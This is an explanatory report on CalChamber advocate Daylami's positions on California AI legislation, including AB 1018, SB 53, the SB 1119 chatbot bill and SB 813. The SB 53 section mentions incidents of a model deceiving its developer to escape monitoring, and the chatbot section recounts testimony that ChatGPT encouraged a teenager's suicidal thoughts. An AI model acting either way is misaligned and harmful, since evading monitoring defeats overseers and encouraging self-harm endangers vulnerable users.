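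Several changes matched requests Daylami's coalition had made in 2025, including removing outside audits and allowing general notices. The last version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), also required a consequential decision to be "made about a natural person". This wording would have excluded climate models and software for planning a company's expansion, both of which the coalition had used as examples.

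It was still concerned about mass notices, however. An "adverse outcome" included not selecting someone for an opportunity, so staffing agencies might still have had to write to many rejected candidates. The loose definition of disparate impact also remained, though it mattered less once the assessments were removed.

The bill appears to have died without a final vote. It was ready for a vote of the full Senate on August 30, the day before the session ended, and CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) records no vote after that. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) also omits it from a list of key measures that passed. There is no good basis for crediting the bill's failure to CalChamber alone, since it had more than 70 opponents the year before and both houses had only a day left to approve the new text.

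### The workplace bills

The Legislature also passed two bills specifically about automated decisions at work. There is no clear evidence that Daylami handled either bill for CalChamber, which has a separate policy advocate for labor.

Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. It was one of 29 bills that CalChamber labeled "cost drivers" that year because it said they would raise costs. CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* (2025) describes SB 7 as the only one of them to pass with its most problematic provisions intact. CalChamber said the governor had agreed that the bill was too broad.

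Newsom signed a different version, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. CalChamber had led the opposition, objecting to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Unions had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills, including protections for workers, and had tied their support for his possible presidential campaign to his decisions. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven.

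From July 2027, SB 947 will bar employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire someone. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on an ADS must have a person corroborate the result and notify the worker. The law goes further than the limit Daylami's coalition had proposed for AB 1018, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision but relies mainly on the ADS.

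## Other AI bills, from school lessons to frontier-model reporting

### The AI literacy law

Daylami has written about AB 2876 more often than any other AI bill. Four of the eleven posts on her CalChamber author page promote the 2024 bill, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, on teaching schoolchildren about AI. CalChamber sponsored the bill. Only a legislator can introduce a bill in California, but an outside group can sponsor one, which usually means proposing the idea, helping to draft the text and lobbying for it. The legislator remains the author and decides which amendments to accept.

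AB 2876 defines AI literacy as knowing how AI works and how to use it, including its limits and ethical implications. The state's Instructional Quality Commission, which advises on what schools teach, must consider adding AI literacy to the curriculum frameworks for math, science and history–social science when it next revises them. It must also consider the subject when it next sets criteria for textbooks in those fields. The law does not require the commission to add AI literacy, and it creates no course or test.

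In her posts, Daylami calls the AI literacy bill sponsored by CalChamber a "crucial first step". The earliest of the four posts on her author page is headlined *CalChamber-Sponsored Bill Prepares Future Workforce in AI Literacy*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047. CalChamber's *Final Status Report Shows Major Battles for Business* (2024) lists it among the year's successes.

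### SB 53 and reporting by frontier developers

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener added several of its recommendations to SB 53, which until then had covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers.

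The strictest duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million the year before. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

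When such a company releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Smaller companies that pass the computing threshold have lighter disclosure duties but must also report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

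The law protects employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain colleagues. It does not protect contractors. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them monthly on any investigation.

SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's testing, audit and shutdown requirements and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and safeguards in a framework, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish the framework, breaking it or not reporting an incident. A company with a weak framework could therefore comply by publishing and following it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty based on a share of the cost of training.

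#### CalChamber's requests

Daylami testified on SB 53 before the Assembly privacy committee on July 16, 2025. Her position was "opposed unless amended", milder than her "strong opposition" to SB 1047 a year earlier. She thanked Wiener's staff for their outreach and said there was "some place to go" on several issues, according to the CalMatters hearing transcript.

CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association sent a joint letter after Wiener amended the bill on September 5. The committee's analysis reproduces much of the letter but names no individual signer, so Daylami's only documented role is her testimony. The table combines the requests from the letter and the testimony.

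| Request | Result in the September text |
|---|---|
| Remove outside audits | Removed |
| Narrow the definitions of catastrophic risk and safety incidents | Narrowed |
| Require less detailed disclosure | Partly met: assessments of internal use go to the state confidentially |
| Regulate by model risk, not developer size | Not met: the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million |
| Limit enforcement to material violations | Not met, though the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million |
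| Allow time to correct violations | Not met |
| Exclude models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified | No explicit exclusion |

Daylami pressed hardest on audits. She told the committee that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make anyone safer. The governor's experts, by contrast, had argued that developers alone could not fully understand the risks and that outside evaluators were more independent. The committee had proposed delaying the audits until 2030 because there were still few qualified auditors.

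She also said that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, had passed without an audit requirement. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), had called New York's audits arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. The committee dropped that statement from its September analysis.

The committee's July amendments included a 30-day grace period for correcting the least serious violations, which was more than CalChamber ended up with. The September text replaced the graded penalties with a single maximum. The coalition complained that this text contained no right to correct a violation, and wanted at least 60 days to do so.

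CalChamber had expert support for its objection to regulating developers by size. The governor's group had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. But Wiener and the committee had added the revenue test to spare start-ups, and simply removing it would have put more of them under the full rules. In 2025 CalChamber also opposed AB 412, a bill on copyrighted training data. Its later status report, CalChamber (2026), objects that the bill would put smaller AI companies and start-ups at a disadvantage.

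The coalition called the whistleblower rules unnecessary, saying existing law already protected employees who reported illegal or unsafe practices. But the experts had found that an AI company could create a serious danger, or ignore its own safety policy, without breaking any existing law.

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who spoke for the bill, told the July hearing that even AI developers did not understand the technology well and that the reporting rules would supply missing information. Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates, wrote that SB 53 would formalise what leading developers already did. The company argued that without the law, they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete.

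In the September letter, CalChamber acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but kept its position. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

### Elections, prices and vehicle cameras

Daylami also wrote about three narrower campaigns. In 2024 she covered a coalition's request that Newsom veto a bill against election disinformation, almost certainly AB 2655, also by Berman. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label certain deceptive AI-generated content about elections. She wrote that the bill rested on false assumptions and could have a chilling effect online. Newsom signed AB 2655 that September, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

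The same year, she opposed a bill to regulate pricing algorithms, software that companies use to set or recommend prices, calling the proposed rules "duplicative and unnecessary". The bill did not become law. A similar bill, SB 295, followed in 2025 and would have barred pricing algorithms that used competitors' nonpublic data. CalChamber labelled it a cost driver, and it failed on the Assembly floor that September. Daylami's part in the campaign against SB 295 is not documented.

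She also urged Newsom to veto a bill requiring disclosures about cameras inside vehicles, saying it would make it much harder for carmakers and technology companies to offer safety features. Despite industry opposition, California soon adopted such rules when Newsom signed a law on in-vehicle cameras in 2023.

### Chatbots for children

The Legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. Newsom signed SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, and vetoed AB 1064, which would have set more substantial limits, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. There is no clear evidence that Daylami worked on either.

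Daylami's role is documented in the next round of bills, in 2026. Padilla introduced SB 1119, and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan carried a nearly identical bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. The bills required chatbot companies to assess risks to children every year, undergo outside audits, follow a protocol when a child is in crisis, and provide parental controls and time limits. They also restricted advertising and the use of children's data, and let people sue.

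Maria Raine, a clinical social worker, spoke in support of SB 1119 at the April 20 hearing (transcript in CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Her 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide a year earlier. She said he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and within months it had become his closest companion and was encouraging his suicidal thoughts. Padilla cited an investigation by Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab, which found that existing safeguards did not reliably keep chatbots from encouraging harmful behavior in minors.

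Daylami said Raine's testimony was "not lost on us" and took an "oppose unless amended" position. She welcomed the bill's general approach, which kept AI tools open to children under different levels of protection, and its use of an existing age-verification law. Most of her objections were about definitions and liability:

- The bill listed four kinds of harm. She thought companies could work with financial harm, privacy and discrimination because the law already had standards for them, but that psychological harm to a "reasonable child" was hard to apply to everyone under 18.
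- The attorney general could share companies' sensitive information from audits with people outside government.
- Courts might judge risk assessments in hindsight, so companies would have to foresee and remove nearly every risk before release.
- Publishing detailed safety assessments could discourage companies from writing candid ones.

The objection about age is persuasive, because a safeguard suited to a seven-year-old may make little sense for a 17-year-old. The committee's chair, Christopher Cabaldon, accepted that difference but said it was partly up to industry to suggest better definitions. The Children's Advocacy Institute also opposed the bill unless amended, for nearly the opposite reason, objecting that it prohibited harm to children only if the harm was severe.

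The committee approved the bill 4-0. Daylami had published her comments on the bill before Padilla's latest amendments, but CalChamber still held the same position in July. By then it also objected to the right to sue.

Lecher (2026) reported on September 10, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, that Newsom had signed a set of children's online safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions. SB 1119 and AB 2023 both included time limits, so at least one of them probably became law.

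CalChamber opposed two other chatbot bills that year, though Daylami has no documented role in that opposition. It said SB 300, also by Padilla, would expand the 2025 law before anyone knew whether that law worked. It also opposed AB 1988 unless amended. That bill, which would have made chatbots pause a conversation when a user appeared to be in crisis, died in a Senate committee in June.

### The AI cost drivers of April 2026

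In April 2026 CalChamber added five AI bills to its list of cost drivers. Its president, Jennifer Barrera, said they would make the state less affordable and weaken industries that pay billions of dollars in taxes. The announcement does not mention Daylami, and her role on these bills is not documented. CalChamber lists several of them under labor, health or energy rather than under her subjects.

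| Bill | Main effect, according to CalChamber | Status on July 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2027 | Restrict the creation and improvement of workplace technology | Died in an Assembly committee in May |
| SB 951 | Extend layoff-notice rules to technology's effects on hiring and staffing | Before an Assembly committee |
| AB 1979 | Bar AI health care tools from work involving professional judgment | Before a Senate committee; CalChamber neutral |
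| AB 2575 | Make health facilities disclose AI tools to workers on request, and add liability | Before a Senate committee |
| SB 1011 | Restrict utilities' use of automated decision systems | On the Senate's inactive file |

These summaries come from an opponent and are not always consistent. In April, CalChamber said AB 1979 sought to ban health care tools for activity "involving professional judgment". In July, CalChamber (2026) said the original bill "would have banned" AI tools in health care, which is much broader. By then CalChamber had dropped its opposition because amendments had eased the bill's oversight requirements and liability rules. It is unclear whether AB 1979, AB 2575 or SB 951 became law.

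Supporters of another health bill, SB 903, argued for limiting AI in clinical work at the April hearing where Daylami discussed chatbots. Padilla, its author, said AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but should not replace them. The California Behavioral Health Association warned that chatbots could mishandle a crisis and give patients a false sense of a therapeutic relationship. CalChamber opposed SB 903 unless amended, but TechNet and the California Medical Association gave the main testimony for changing it.

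### Voluntary checks on frontier models

Audits of frontier models returned in 2026, this time as a voluntary system. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, has "independent verification organizations" assess the risks of AI models. McNerney's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) describes it alongside a companion bill, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Newsom signed both in September, according to CIO Dive.

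CalChamber opposed SB 813 unless amended. The version it criticised in July would have had a state commission develop standards and decide which auditors qualified. CalChamber asked where the commission would find the expertise and money, and how California's requirements would fit with existing ones. The final law puts the Government Operations Agency in charge instead. The agency must set requirements for the verifiers' expertise, methods and independence, according to a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney.

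McNerney argued that AI needed more oversight as the public learned about its dangers. Participation is voluntary, which avoids the compulsory audits Daylami had opposed in SB 53 but lets developers refuse to have outsiders examine their models. It is unclear whether CalChamber dropped its opposition before the bill passed, and Daylami's role is not documented.

### What CalChamber says it would accept

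CalChamber says it wants AI rules that are based on risk, focused on specific uses and consistent nationwide. Daylami called for national rules in her testimony on SB 1047. CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) says the concerns behind SB 1047 are global and need federal solutions, and that fragmenting the rules would make California less safe.

CalChamber wants more from AI bills than a narrow scope or risk assessments. It opposed SB 1119, which dealt with one use of AI and required risk assessments, and AB 2575 and SB 1011, which each covered a single sector. Its objections were mainly about liability, unclear definitions or the burden on companies. SB 53 made some allowance for national consistency, but CalChamber still wanted further changes. The law overrides local rules on frontier models and lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as equivalent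 to the state's reporting requirements if they are at least as strict.

The bills CalChamber supported mostly put no new duties on AI companies. AB 2876 was about what schools teach, and AB 2298, a 2026 bill, takes much the same approach to cybersecurity skills. Another, SB 690, would protect websites from some privacy lawsuits. It became neutral on an AI procurement bill, AB 2653, after the bill's author replaced the new requirements with a study group.

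There are exceptions. CalChamber moved to support AB 2561, a bill on privacy settings, after amendments that it said strengthened consumer protections in a more balanced way. It also became neutral on AB 1979, even though the bill still had oversight and liability rules for AI in health care.
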